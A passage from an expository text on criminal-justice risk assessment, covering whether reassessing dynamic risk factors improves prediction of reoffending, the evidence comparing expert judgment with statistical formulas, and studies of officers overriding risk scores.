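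Slobogin (2024) would keep risk prediction but make release the default. The law would set a range of sentences in proportion to the crime, and a prisoner would leave at the low end unless a statistical tool found a high risk of violent crime. One of his main aims is to reduce the prison population. Under this rule, an innocent man such as Malkinson wouldn't have to show remorse to get out. But his release at the low end would still depend on the tool not rating him high risk, and it would probably count his wrongful conviction against him.

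## Does reassessment improve prediction?

Some people want to score only the fixed record, while others want to score what can change. Researchers can test this disagreement by reassessing people. If a man's convictions already reflect his drinking and temper, scoring him again in six months should add almost nothing, but if his risk rises and falls with those problems, the newer score should predict better than the old one.

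The studies seem to contradict each other, partly because they test different things. Some test whether changeable items improve on predictions from the record when staff collect both on the same day. Others compare how well a newer and an older score predict outcomes for the same person. A few test whether the change between two scores improves prediction beyond the newer score alone, for example whether a man whose score has fallen to five is a better or worse risk than a man who was at five all along.

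### Following one man for 120 days

Suppose a probation officer scores a man at 42 out of 100 when his supervision starts. On day 90 she scores him again and gets 50, because he has started drinking and lost his room. On day 120 he commits a new offense. A study that uses only first scores would record that offense under a score of 42. Howard and Dixon split cases like his into two periods, one for each score.

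| Period | Score in force | New offense |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 to day 90 | 42 | No |
| Day 90 to day 120 | 50 | Yes |

They analyze these rows with Cox regression, a survival model that estimates how the hazard depends on the score. For day 120, the model compares the man's 50 points with the latest scores of everyone who has not yet reoffended. It does the same for every day on which somebody reoffends, and finds the weight per point that best explains who reoffended when. It can also handle people who drop out. A man who goes back to prison on day 200 for breaking a rule counts as offense-free until then and is left out of later comparisons.

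The result is a hazard ratio, the number by which each extra point multiplies the hazard. In the English and Welsh data, each point a person gained after the first assessment multiplied the hazard of violent reoffending by 1.058, so the man's eight extra points would multiply it by about 1.57.

The C index measures how well a score ranks people by how soon they reoffend. It is the share of pairs in which the person who reoffended sooner had the higher score. If just one person in a pair reoffended, the pair counts only if researchers followed the other person for at least as long as the first took to reoffend.

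| Man | Outcome | First score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali | Reoffends on day 120 | 42 | 50 |
| Ben | Reoffends on day 300 | 45 | 45 |
| Carl | No new offense in two years | 40 | 38 |

The first scores correctly rank Ali and Ben above Carl but wrongly rank Ben above Ali. Two of the three pairs are in order, so C is 0.67. The latest scores put all three pairs in order, so C is 1. C is usually a little lower than the AUC for the same people, because it is harder to tell early reoffenders from late ones than to tell reoffenders from everyone else.

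### What changeable items add on the day

Howard and Dixon calculated C for the OASys Violence Predictor in three ways, using their 196,493 cases.

| Items in the score | All violence | Homicide and wounding |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed items only | .7048 | .7313 |
| Fixed items and first ratings of changeable ones | .7182 | .7367 |
| Fixed items and latest ratings of changeable ones | .7230 | .7449 |

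Adding the first ratings of the changeable items raised C by .0134 for all violence and .0054 for homicide and wounding. For all violence, the fixed items alone put 7,048 of every 10,000 pairs of people in the right order, and adding the first ratings raised that to 7,182. These gains may overstate what the changeable items add, because the weights on the fixed items came from a formula that contained both kinds. A formula fitted to the fixed items alone would probably have narrowed the gap.

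Tools for men who have committed sexual offenses look somewhat better. A 2018 meta-analysis by van den Berg and colleagues pooled 13 samples with 3,747 people and found a hazard ratio of 1.08 for sexual recidivism when researchers added a dynamic tool to a static one. If that ratio applies to each point, a man who scores ten points higher on the dynamic tool than another man with the same record would have about twice the hazard. A point doesn't mean the same thing on every tool, so the pooled figure is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that dynamic tools add information the record lacks, even when staff measure needs only once.

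### A newer score against an older one

Updating the ratings raised the gain over the fixed items from .0134 to .0182 for all violence, and from .0054 to .0136 for homicide and wounding. This put another 48 pairs in every 10,000 in the right order for all violence, and 82 for homicide and wounding. Howard and Dixon put the improvement at between one-fifteenth and one-ninth of the distance from "medium" to "large" accuracy, by a common rule of thumb. Staff were completing about 860,000 assessments a year, which they also used to plan sentences and choose treatment.

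The gain might have been larger if officers had reassessed people more carefully. Only 51% of people still under supervision without a violent offense had a second assessment within the four months that guidelines recommended. In about 60% of reassessments, all of the score's changeable answers were the same as before. Some officers probably copied old answers, but many of the people may not have changed.

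How much updating helps seems to depend on which items staff update and how often. Lee and colleagues studied two groups of men under supervision in Canada for sexual offenses, 795 in one study and 4,221 in the other. These are the C values for any recidivism in the larger study, which counted breaches of supervision as recidivism.

| Tool | First score only | New score every 180 days | New score at every assessment |
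|---|---|---|---|
| ACUTE-2007 | .678 | .680 | .708 |
| STABLE-2007 | .693 | .692 | .696 |

Officers typically filled in ACUTE-2007, which covers things like drinking and access to victims, about once a month. Using all of those scores instead of only the first raised C, the share of pairs ranked in the right order, by .03. Updating only twice a year lost nearly all of that gain. For new sexual offenses alone, updating raised C from .626 to .671, but only 104 men committed one and the margins of error overlap. In the smaller study, updating ACUTE-2007 raised C from .635 to .667 for any recidivism but did not improve prediction of violence.

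STABLE-2007 matters more to the question of reform, since lasting change should show up mainly in its slower-changing items. Updating its scores barely improved prediction. Models using the updated scores did fit the data better on a separate measure, so the small improvement is probably real. A man's first score predicted nearly as well as his latest, either because few men changed much or because the tool did not detect change when it happened.

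Lee and colleagues also report that STABLE-2007 predicted recidivism best just after an assessment. C was .746 when they counted only recidivism within 30 days of an assessment and .696 when they allowed 180 days. These results don't establish whether C fell because the scores were older or because men who reoffend quickly differ from those who reoffend later. Scores from the first assessment did about as well on the 30-day test (.745), but many of the men who reoffended that soon may have had only one assessment, in which case their first score was also their newest.

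Other studies of adults mostly had similar results. *Using a reassessment framework to determine critical case management needs* (2023) followed 2,076 people on parole in the Australian state of Victoria, where officers rate acute, or fast-changing, problems about once a week. Updated scores on the Dynamic Risk Assessment for Offender Re-entry (DRAOR) predicted better than first scores. Combining criminal history with the latest ratings of acute problems gave the best predictions, because each supplied information the other lacked.

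A few studies found much larger gains. *The Relationship Between Patterns of Change in Dynamic Risk and Strength Scores* (Wanamaker and Brown, 2021) describes an earlier study, led by Brown, of 136 men leaving Canadian federal prisons. The AUC was .81 for fixed factors alone and .89 with reassessed needs added. Much of this gain may come from chance, given the small sample, and from careful research ratings. The large field studies show no gain of similar size.

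PATTERN, the American federal prison tool, also predicts better at the last assessment than at the first. The National Institute of Justice found that its AUC for general recidivism within three years rose from .739 to .775 for men and from .747 to .776 for women. But much of the fall in men's scores came from getting older, and staff could update a man's age without asking him anything. Other points depend on misconduct reports. The improvement shows that a current score predicts better than an old one, but not that measuring needs again produced all of the gain.

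Designers have begun to build tools for repeated use. *Dynamic Prediction of Reoffending in Individuals Given Community Sentences* (Yukhnenko, Blackwood and colleagues, 2025) presents OxMore, a new tool for monitoring risk during a community sentence.

These comparisons all test how well a score ranks people. Lee and colleagues did not test calibration, and they note that little is known about which percentage to attach to an updated score. The percentages in a typical table come from people's first scores. A man who reaches the same score after two years without reoffending has already passed the riskiest period, so the table's percentage is probably too high for him.

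### Does the change itself carry information?

Van den Berg and colleagues also pooled studies of change scores. In six samples with 1,980 people, improvement on a dynamic tool had a hazard ratio of 0.91 for sexual recidivism, after allowing for the record and the first score. For violent recidivism, the ratio was 0.93. A ratio below 1 means that people who improved more reoffended less.

It is tempting to conclude that improvement itself is evidence of reform. Davies, Lloyd and Polaschek (2023), in *Does Risk Change Simply Indicate Current Risk for Recidivism or Something More?*, explain why that doesn't follow. Researchers usually put the first score and the change into one model:

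log of the hazard = a × first score + b × (latest score − first score)

Rearranging the terms gives

log of the hazard = b × latest score + (a − b) × first score

If a model predicts an outcome from a person's first score and the change score (the latest score minus the first), and gives both the same weight, the first score cancels out and the prediction depends only on the latest score. The change score will still be a strong predictor in this model, because adding it to the first score gives the latest score. To find out whether change itself matters, researchers have to test whether the change score improves prediction when the latest score is already in the model.

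Howard and Dixon's figures allow this test. For violent reoffending, a was .0597 and b was .0563, which are almost equal. Take three men:

| Man | First score | Latest score | Hazard compared with the man who stayed at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed high | 50 | 50 | Same |
| Came down | 50 | 40 | 43% lower |
| Always lower | 40 | 40 | 45% lower |

A man whose score fell to 40 is about 3% riskier than a man whose score was always 40, a difference too small to matter. A person who lowers his score can therefore fairly be treated like others who have that score, but the result gives less support for giving him extra credit for the effort of lowering it. These figures are limited because few people's scores fell by as much as ten points and the model assumes that falls matter as much as rises. For homicide and wounding, the man whose score fell would have about a 12% lower hazard than the man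 who was always at 40, but these offenses were rare enough that chance could explain the difference.

Results were similar for PATTERN in prison. Among men, each point on the first assessment was associated with about 5% higher odds of general recidivism, and each one-point increase afterward with about 6% higher odds.

Problems that change quickly may be an exception. In *Do Some Dynamic Risk Factors Signal Imminent Recidivism?* (2023), the same three researchers studied high-risk men on parole in New Zealand whose officers used the DRAOR. A recent rise in acute problems predicted imminent recidivism even after they allowed for the current acute score. This suggests that if two men have the same score, the one whose problems have recently worsened may be more likely to reoffend soon. How much a man's acute scores varied also helped to predict imminent recidivism, but variation in the slower-changing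 items did not.

The evidence for this exception is not strong. Davies's doctoral thesis, *An Investigation of How Change in Dynamic Risk and Protective Factors*, tested several ways of measuring change in 966 high-risk men on parole in New Zealand. The latest assessment was the best predictor, and neither averaging earlier scores nor adding measures of change clearly improved on it. The article reports some analyses from the thesis, so the two are not independent. Their results may differ because they tested different kinds of change over different lengths of time.

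Wanamaker and Brown instead fitted a trend line to three to five assessments of each of 11,953 men under community supervision in Alberta, Canada, and tested whether its slope predicted new charges and breaches of supervision. A falling risk score went with fewer new charges, fewer violent charges and fewer breaches. Rising scores for strengths, such as friends who stay out of trouble, predicted fewer breaches but not fewer charges. The three-year follow-up began at the first assessment, though, so some of the later ratings may have come after the new charge. An officer who knows a man has just been arrested will probably rate him as worse, which would link worsening scores to reoffending even if the change came after the arrest.

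Whether reassessment appears to improve prediction can depend on the method of analysis. Wanamaker and Brown describe two theses that used the same records of 3,498 people on parole in New Zealand. One found that monthly averages of acute ratings did not predict reconviction at any point, while the other found that changes in those ratings improved predictions based on people's records.

### Studies that found nothing

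Morgan and colleagues planned to assess 133 Texas parolees on release and monthly for at least six months. They found no connection between changes in the ratings and who failed in the community. Unreliable ratings may have hidden a real connection, and the sample was too small to detect gains of the size that Howard and Dixon found. Even if half the men had failed, the margin of error around an AUC of .70 would have been about .09 either way. Comparing two scores for the same men is more precise, but not precise enough to detect a gain of .005.

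Viljoen, Gray and colleagues, in *Does Reassessment of Risk Improve Predictions?*, ran a more careful test with young people. Trained research assistants assessed 156 people aged 12 to 18 on probation around Vancouver, using two common tools, and tried to repeat this every three months for a year. They completed 624 assessments. The researchers then checked charges over two years and asked the young people about their own offending. They tested three reasons why reassessment might help:

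- Scores may expire, so that a first score predicts the next three months better than the second year. In fact it predicted equally well throughout.
- People may change, so that a boy who usually scores 20 is more likely to offend after he scores 25. Departures from a person's own average did not predict his offending.
- Assessors may learn more about a person each time. Later assessments were no more accurate than first ones, even though the assessors knew the young people better.

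These results deserve more weight than the Texas ones because the assistants had to show that they could score reliably before working alone. But they could pass with totals as much as five points away from an expert's, and a real change over three months could easily be smaller than that. The tools may also be poor at picking up change. Viljoen, Shaffer and colleagues found that young people's rankings on these two tools were about as stable over a year as their rankings on a checklist of psychopathic traits, which are not expected to change quickly. Of the many links they tested between change scores and reoffending over six months, about 22% were statistically significant, but only one, for changes in friendships, remained so after a correction for the number of tests. However, researchers who followed 200 young people on probation found that updated scores on one of the same tools predicted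 reoffending better than first scores.

Studies of treatment disagree on whether measured change helps predict later violence or reoffending. Tanner-Dempsey (2023), in *Does Within-Treatment Change on Dynamic Risk Factors and Psychopathology Predict Recidivism*, studied 164 people with violent convictions who finished a residential program in New Zealand. They improved substantially on most tests of anger, attitudes to crime and similar problems, but none of the improvements reliably predicted less reoffending. *Youth violence assessment instruments* (2021) reports the same for 90 boys who completed a program for violent offenders. By contrast, Hogan and Olver (2019), in *Static and Dynamic Assessment of Violence Risk Among Discharged Forensic Patients*, found that change scores from two tools helped predict violence among 82 patients leaving a secure hospital.

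A change score from the end of treatment is old by the time most people reoffend. A man may leave a program calmer than he arrived and lose that gain within a year without anyone measuring the loss. Viljoen and colleagues suggested this explanation for an earlier study, in which improvement at discharge did not predict reoffending by young people over eight years. It would reconcile these null results with the parole studies, where officers kept updating the scores, but it can't explain the Vancouver study, where the scores were also updated.

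The studies of adults and young people, taken together, favor a small benefit from reassessment. Viljoen and colleagues list 14 studies of adults in which changes in total scores predicted reoffending and three in which they did not. This count probably overstates the evidence for a benefit, because journals may be more willing to publish positive results. The largest field study also found a gain, and with thousands of cases it could detect an effect that a study of 133 people would usually miss.

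### Scores that move when people do not

A person's risk score can fall even if the person hasn't changed. Suppose a prison offers a course to everyone who scores 50 or more. Some of them have a true level of 45 but scored 50 because an officer misread the file. Their next scores will probably be closer to 45, so the course will seem to have worked even if it did nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it is one reason to compare people who take a course with similar people who don't.

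Errors like this can make a change score predict reoffending even though nobody has changed. For example, 200 men might all score 50 at first, when half should have scored 45 and half 55. A second, more accurate assessment gives each man his correct score. The men whose scores fell will reoffend less than those whose scores rose, and a researcher could easily conclude that the men whose scores fell had improved.

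Howard and Dixon's results are hard to explain by random error alone. If the two ratings were equally noisy readings of a fixed trait, the best estimate would be their average, and the change would have half the weight of the first rating. For alcohol, the weight was .051 for the first rating and .047 for the change. For temper, attitudes and accommodation, the change had more weight than the first rating. Only employability came close to half, with .056 for the first rating and .035 for the change, which fits the researchers' suspicion that it reflects a lasting trait. Still, officers may simply have known people better by the second assessment. The Vancouver researchers found no sign of that, but their assistants saw the young people far less often than a probation officer would.

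People's questionnaire scores can also improve because they learn which answers look good. In Tanner-Dempsey's study, participants gave more socially desirable answers at the end of treatment than at the start, which may explain some of their improvement.

Supervision can distort the results in either direction, because officers act on the scores. In England and Wales, the scores help determine how closely a person is supervised. Suppose 100 people's scores rise to a level at which 40 would normally reoffend. Their officers visit more often, find some of them a place to live, and only 25 reoffend. The higher scores will look too high, although they were correct and useful. Closer supervision can also make a score look better than it is, because an officer who visits every week will catch more breaches. That could have inflated the figures for any recidivism in Lee and colleagues' study. It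 can't account for all of the gain from updating ACUTE-2007, because the larger study also found a gain for new violent and sexual charges.

### An experiment that would settle it

More assessments won't show whether lowering a risk factor lowers the risk of reoffending. Stone, Lloyd and colleagues (2023) had 92,104 assessments of 3,421 people on parole in New Zealand, about 27 for each person. Even records that detailed can't show whether a man avoided reoffending because he drank less or because something else changed at the same time.

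To separate these, researchers would have to change the factor themselves, for some people and not for others. They could randomly assign half of a group of people with a drinking problem to treatment. Raters who don't know who received it would measure everyone's drinking at the start and at fixed times afterward, preferably with a blood or breath test as well as an interview. Officers would supervise both groups in the same way, regardless of their scores. The researchers would count only offenses committed after the ratings.

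If the treated group drank less but reoffended just as often, drinking would be only a marker of risk, and a tool that lowered people's scores for completing treatment would underestimate their risk. If the treated group drank less and reoffended less, drinking would be a likely cause, though the treatment might have worked another way, such as by getting people away from old friends. A second trial that reduced drinking by different means, such as medication, would help to rule that out. If reoffending fell roughly in line with drinking in both trials, it would be hard to explain the results any other way.

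Such trials would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in reoffending from 50% to 45%. Each group would be more than ten times the size of the whole Texas study. Each trial would also test only one factor, and a tool may have seven or more. Researchers could start with alcohol, which had the strongest evidence in the OASys data and which a test can measure without relying on an officer's opinion.

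A separate trial could test the effect of acting on a lower score. Among people whose scores had fallen, researchers could randomly assign half to lighter supervision and leave supervision unchanged for the rest. If the two groups reoffended at similar rates, officers could have some confidence in relaxing supervision after a score falls, even without knowing why it fell. The same trial would be much harder to justify for people whose scores had risen, since half would miss help their officers thought they needed.

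## Do people recognize reform better than formulas do?

Reassessment improves predictions a little, but only if somebody notices a change and records it. An officer who has met a man every week for a year may be sure that he has changed, even though his score has barely moved. Many agencies let the officer override the score. Whether that is wise depends on how well people recognize change. Psychologists have been comparing expert judgment with formulas for more than 70 years.

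### The man with the broken leg

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, gathered about 20 of these comparisons in a 1954 book. The formula did at least as well as the experts in every one. Meehl still thought a person should sometimes overrule it. In his example, a formula predicts that a professor will very likely go to the movies tonight, and then we learn that the professor has broken his leg. We should drop the prediction, even though the formula has no item for broken legs.

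The broken-leg example is convincing because a broken leg almost certainly keeps a man at home and is too rare for any designer to have enough cases to give it a weight. A few facts about prisoners are similar. A stroke that leaves a man unable to walk makes another burglary very unlikely, whatever his record. The near-blindness of Calvin Alexander, a Louisiana prisoner who was denied a parole hearing because of his score, may come close.

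Many people who come before a parole board have finished a course, given up drugs or received a job offer. None of these makes a new offense nearly impossible, and they are common enough for researchers to count how often people with each of them reoffend. If a job offer lowers the risk, a designer can add it to the formula. A board member who overrides the score whenever someone has a job offer will override a large share of the scores she sees, and will probably give the same offer more weight on some days than on others.

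### Why formulas usually predict better

By 1986 Meehl had nearly 90 comparisons of experts with formulas, and hardly half a dozen leaned even slightly toward the expert. Dawes, Faust and Meehl put the total at close to 140 in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (1993), with a few exceptions to this pattern, mostly in medicine. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts were clearly better in 6% to 16%. A later review of 67 studies found a 13% advantage for formulas in its most rigorous comparisons. The advantage is consistent but modest, and many results were close to ties.

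Part of the explanation is that a formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, while experts often know which facts matter but combine them inconsistently. Dawes and colleagues describe a study in which pathologists rated nine features of biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine feature ratings modestly predicted survival.

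People also neglect base rates. If 10 of every 100 parolees commit a violent offense and a board member expects violence from 30, he will be wrong about at least 20 of them, even if he ranks everyone's risk correctly. People also react to irrelevant details, such as a man's cold stare at a hearing. A formula leaves out everything that isn't on its list, including the stare and the broken leg.

Researchers have tried to isolate experts' intuition by separating the part of their judgments that a simple weighted sum of the facts can reproduce from the consistent part that it can't. Dawes and colleagues report that only the first part is related to what later happens.

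Giving experts the formula's answer and letting them improve on it doesn't seem to help either, although researchers had tried this in only a few settings by 1993. In one experiment, people picked which baseball player had won an award. The researchers told them that the candidate whose team finished higher won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who didn't, apparently because they used the rule less often.

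Dawes tested his own colleagues at the University of Oregon, who had agreed to stop reading applications from graduate students below a certain score. He secretly gave them some applications from below the line whose authors had other strengths. Nobody noticed, and nobody rated any of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission, because for each one there was an applicant above the line with a comparable strength. A parole board can make the mistake of crediting a man with a strength without comparing him to others who share it. If a man with a 65% estimated risk of reoffending has finished a drug course, his prospects may still be worse than those of a man at 40% who has also finished it. Unlike a graduate program, though, a parole board doesn't have a fixed number of places, so the man at 40% doesn't take a place from him.

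### What interviewers added in Pennsylvania

One of the studies that Dawes and colleagues describe is about parole interviews, so it is closer to parole hearings than the examples from biopsies and baseball. Between October 1977 and May 1978, Pennsylvania's parole interviewers saw 1,035 prisoners. They had reports from prison staff and a case analyst, and after the interview they rated each man's prospects under supervision, his risk of future crime, his risk of dangerous crime and his potential for assault. The parole board made a final decision in 743 cases and followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one.

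About a quarter of the people released failed within a year by committing a crime, absconding or breaking the rules of parole. None of the interviewers' ratings predicted who would fail. Their highest correlation with any outcome was .06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A three-item formula reached .22, which is still weak. Among people who committed new crimes, the interviewers' ratings of potential for assault had a correlation of .27 with how serious the crimes were, compared with .45 for whether the person had ever used heroin.

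The study is strong evidence against the idea that an interview reveals who has reformed, because the interviewers met the prisoners and had all the information the formula used. It has a large gap, though, because the board refused parole to about 15% of the men, and the study couldn't observe how they would have done on release. The results therefore wouldn't show it if interviewers were good at spotting the very worst risks. But among the men who were released, the interviewers' finer distinctions were almost no help in predicting who would fail on parole.

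The formula's three items were the type of offense, the number of convictions, and the number of times the man had broken the rules during his last year in prison. The last item can improve with his behavior. So the formula used some of the evidence of recent conduct that interviewers also had but apparently did not use well.

### Same facts or more facts

Meehl's ground rule was that the expert and the formula should have the same information. That is the right way to test which combines facts better, but it leaves out the main purpose of a hearing. If two men's files contain the same six facts, an expert who has only the files can't tell that one man has changed.

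Dawes and colleagues found that most studies gave the expert either the same information as the formula or, as in Pennsylvania, more. An expert who does worse despite having more information is clearly the poorer predictor, but one who does better may have better judgment or may simply know something the formula's designer left out. In one of the medical exceptions, an intensive care doctor who had examined the patients predicted better than a scoring system, but a later version of the system predicted survival better than doctors did.

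If a hearing reveals an important fact that the score omits, the board should use it in deciding that case, regardless of why the better-informed person is right. The reason matters for what the agency does afterward. If the same sort of fact keeps coming up and keeps predicting success, the agency should add it to the tool, so that a prisoner doesn't depend on getting a board member who happens to ask about it.

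The Hodgkin's study suggests that people may be better at noticing details than at deciding how much each should count. A panel could rate several signs of change, such as whether a man talks about his victim differently than he did last year, and leave the weighting to a formula. The Pennsylvania study doesn't test this idea, because its interviewers rated how risky a man was, not how much he had changed since his conviction.

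### Strangers against a formula

In one of the best-known recent experiments, published in 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked people online with no particular expertise to read short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predict which of them would be arrested again within two years. On average they were right a little over 60% of the time. When the researchers combined the answers of 20 people for each defendant, accuracy rose to 67%, compared with 65% for the risk assessment tool COMPAS. Many readers took this as evidence that the tool was no better than a group of strangers.

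Two years later, Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment. Under similar conditions they got nearly the same result, but formulas did better than people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants did not find out after each answer whether they had been right. Dressel and Farid had given their participants this feedback. Formulas also did better when both they and the participants were given more facts about each defendant.

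Parole boards get little feedback on their decisions. Members may hear about it when someone they released commits a notorious crime. They are less likely to hear about the many who settle down, and they never learn what would have happened to the people they refused. The version of the experiment without feedback is therefore closer to their job.

These experiments can't show whether people recognize reform, since the participants never met a defendant and had only a short description to go on.

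### Most overrides raise the score

Probation and prison staff override risk scores every day, which gives researchers far more cases to study than any experiment. Andrews and his colleagues added the override to their needs inventory as a compromise between formulas and professional judgment. If officers notice things the items leave out, the risk levels they choose should predict reoffending better than the original levels.

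The largest study, *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020), followed 259,571 people under supervision in the American federal system for two years. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) used records from Ontario. *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* looked at young people in Quebec, using the youth version of the same family of tools. Cohen and colleagues also describe a smaller Canadian study of adults by Guay and Parent.

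| Group | People | Scores overridden | Share of overrides that raised the level | Prediction after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal supervision | 259,571 | 10.6% | 99% | Worse |
| Ontario | 40,539 | 15.4% | 94% | Worse |
| Quebec, young people | 597 | 32.5% | 93% | No better |
| Canadian adults, Guay and Parent | 3,646 | 6.5% | 39% | Worse |

*A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight tools. When staff changed people's risk levels, the original levels predicted outcomes better than the new ones (AUC .674 versus .593). In Ohio, staff overrode the levels of 7% of about 11,000 young people. Prediction became slightly worse, but the difference could have been due to chance.

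Officers probably lean toward raising supervision levels because they can be blamed if a man on light supervision commits a murder, but not for making a harmless man report every week. Policy also contributes, since nearly half of the federal overrides were for people convicted of sexual offenses, whom the rules allowed officers to move to a higher level whatever their score.

Federal officers also had to give a written reason and get a supervisor's approval for any override that no policy covered. The most common reason, given in a quarter of cases, was substance abuse, which the federal tool already scores. An officer who raises someone's risk level for drug use therefore counts it twice. Supporters of the fixed record accuse designers of the same double counting.

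In the sexual offense cases, the new arrest rate rose with the original risk level, from 6.5% at low to 16.2% at low/moderate and 25% at moderate. Officers' overrides moved 93% of the whole group to the highest level. The AUC fell from .66 to .51 because almost everyone now had the same level, so the levels barely distinguished people who were arrested again from those who weren't.

New arrests of any kind may be the wrong test for these cases, since the officers were presumably worried about sexual offenses. *An Examination of the Professional Override in the Level of Service Inventory* (2014), a thesis on the same Ontario records, found that the changed levels sometimes predicted sexual reoffending slightly better than the original ones, though chance could explain the difference. The changed levels predicted other reoffending worse.

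Staff may not always intend an override as a prediction. Frechette and Lussier (2023), in *Betting Against the Odds*, examined 15,744 cases in Quebec and concluded that overrides arise when the predicted risk doesn't seem to fit how staff want to manage the case. An officer might raise a man's risk level to get him a service that is only available at the higher level. That could be kind, but it puts a false risk level on his file, and a later reader may take it as a judgment that he is dangerous.

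### What closer supervision does to the evidence

If closer supervision prevents offenses, a correct upward override can look like a mistake, just as a correctly raised score can.

Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, found signs that this happens. In Georgia, a tool scored people leaving prison on parole from 1 to 10. It recommended standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialized supervision for 9 or 10, but officers could choose a stricter or more lenient level. Some officers override the tool more than others, and parolees are assigned to officers by chance, so if people with the same score do better under one sort of officer, the officers' choices are the likely explanation. The researchers looked at 8,352 people whose scores were near a cutoff, of whom 1,254 got stricter supervision than the tool recommended and 941 got lighter.

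Overrides to stricter supervision lowered the chance of a new arrest within three years. Assamidanov and Powell take this as a sign that officers notice things the algorithm misses. It could equally mean that closer supervision would have helped anyone near the cutoff, including people the officers did not choose.

Cohen and colleagues rejected the possibility that supervision explained their results because 15% of the people with overrides had a new arrest whether one sorted them by original or changed level. That argument doesn't work, because both totals cover the same people and would match however much crime their officers had prevented. A better reason to doubt that supervision explains everything is that the original scores still predicted well among people whose levels officers had changed. The share with a new arrest rose from 7% at the original low level to 18.7% at low/moderate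 and 27.9% at moderate, although officers had moved nearly half of those at the low level to the highest one.

### When officers lower a score

Almost none of this evidence is about recognizing reform, which would lead an officer to lower a score. Only about 250 of the 27,480 federal overrides lowered the score.

The few cases in which officers lowered a score are encouraging. Federal officers moved 175 people to the low level, about 140 of them from the low/moderate level. Of the 175, 17 (9.7%) had a new arrest within two years. Among everyone originally at the low/moderate level whose score an officer changed at his own discretion, 20.6% had a new arrest. The people whose scores went down were much closer to the low-risk group than to the group their scores had put them in. With only 17 arrests, their true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 15%, but that is still below 20.6%. The comparison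 is rough, because officers had raised the scores of nearly everyone else in it, perhaps for good reasons. The figures also don't show why officers lowered these scores. Some of the people may have been ill or very old, which could lower their risk without any reform.

Results from Georgia are similar. Lighter supervision than the tool recommended had no significant effect on new arrests. People who got it had more felony arrests on their records than people whose officers followed the tool (6.2 on average against 5.6) and more revoked paroles and probations. Yet the share with a new arrest within three years was about the same, 63% against 62%. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that lenient overrides save officers' time without adding to crime. With 941 people, the study could have missed a rise of a few percentage points, so the result is reassuring but doesn't prove that lighter supervision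 is harmless.

Guay and Parent's study is the main evidence against the idea that people recognize reform better than formulas do. Staff lowered 144 risk levels and raised 93, and the changed levels predicted less accurately than the originals. But the published figures combine the reductions and the increases, so the 93 increases could account for much of the lost accuracy.

In the Quebec study of young people, staff were less likely to lower a boy's risk level if he had bad ratings for attitudes, behavior and family. Those ratings already count toward his total score. Some staff may lower a level because they see improvement, and others because they are counting good ratings twice.

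This evidence supports letting an officer lower a score for a stated reason that the tool doesn't already include, but gives much less support for letting an officer raise one. Agencies usually write a single rule for both, although the poor results for overrides come overwhelmingly from those that raise scores.

### Judges who never look

A judge can also ignore a score without formally overriding it. For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Pruss interviewed 23 judges and officials in Pennsylvania about a sentencing tool that the state introduced in 2020. The judges called it "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing". In an early analysis, the state's sentencing commission found that the tool had made no difference to sentences.

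The tool gives a defendant 0 to 18 points based on factors such as age and earlier convictions. After years of public criticism, the commission cut it back so far that judges no longer see the score. For people at low or high risk, a small box on the form is marked "Additional Information", a suggestion that the judge order a background report from the probation department. For everyone else, it is marked "NA". Pruss attributes judges' indifference to these changes, county habits about when to order a report, and poor communication with judges, rather than to distrust of algorithms. Even judges who strongly favored risk assessment disliked this tool.

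Only 15 of the 86 judges Pruss approached agreed to talk, and she thinks they probably knew more about such tools than most. If so, the others may pay even less attention to the tools. For a defendant who has changed, the background report could matter more than the score, because a probation officer can describe his job, family and sobriety in it. But that helps him only if the judge orders the report.

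Other judges use scores selectively. Pruss describes research in Kentucky, where judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar White ones. Wang and colleagues cite another Kentucky analysis, by Megan Stevenson, which found that judges in different counties applied the scores differently. This helped White defendants more overall, but Black and White defendants in the same county saw similar increases in release. The studies differ on whether the disparity comes from individual decisions or from geography, but in both, the same score led to different treatment.

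In Virginia, judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same risk score. But they also used their discretion to protect young people. Because youth predicts reoffending, following the tool would have meant longer sentences for young defendants, and judges often chose not to follow it. Giving judges the power to recognize reform is likely to bring both results. Judges may see change more easily in defendants who remind them of themselves, so an agency that permits downward overrides should check who gets them.

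### Between judgment and formula

Structured professional judgment is meant to keep the expert's judgment but remove its inconsistency. The expert doesn't add up the risk factors, so they could rate a man with a long record as low risk if they think the drinking behind his violence is really over. A points table would allow that only if its designer had given sobriety enough weight.

Hanson writes that scientists and practitioners agree that structured assessments are better than unstructured ones, but disagree about how best to structure them. In a 2009 review he co-wrote of 118 samples of people convicted of sexual offenses, formulas predicted reoffending best, structured professional judgment came second, and unguided judgment was worst. Much of the improvement over unguided judgment seems to come from using a list of factors, and some of it seems to be lost when assessors combine those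 factors by judgment instead of by formula.

That freedom might still be worth keeping if it helped experts see change, since the review's ranking concerns predictions in general. But the study of Australian women in prison gives little reason to think it does.

Better formulas may also make some of the adjustments that people now make by feel. *Beyond Traditional Risk Scores* (2025) applied a random forest, a method that combines many small decision trees, to 45,535 assessments from Quebec to find out whom the ordinary points total misclassifies. Adding up points gives unemployment the same weight for everyone, whereas a tree can treat it as more serious at 25 than at 60. An officer who feels that the total is too high for a 60-year-old woman could be right for a reason that a more flexible formula would also detect, though no formula can detect a change that nobody has recorded.

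### How to test the power to lower a score

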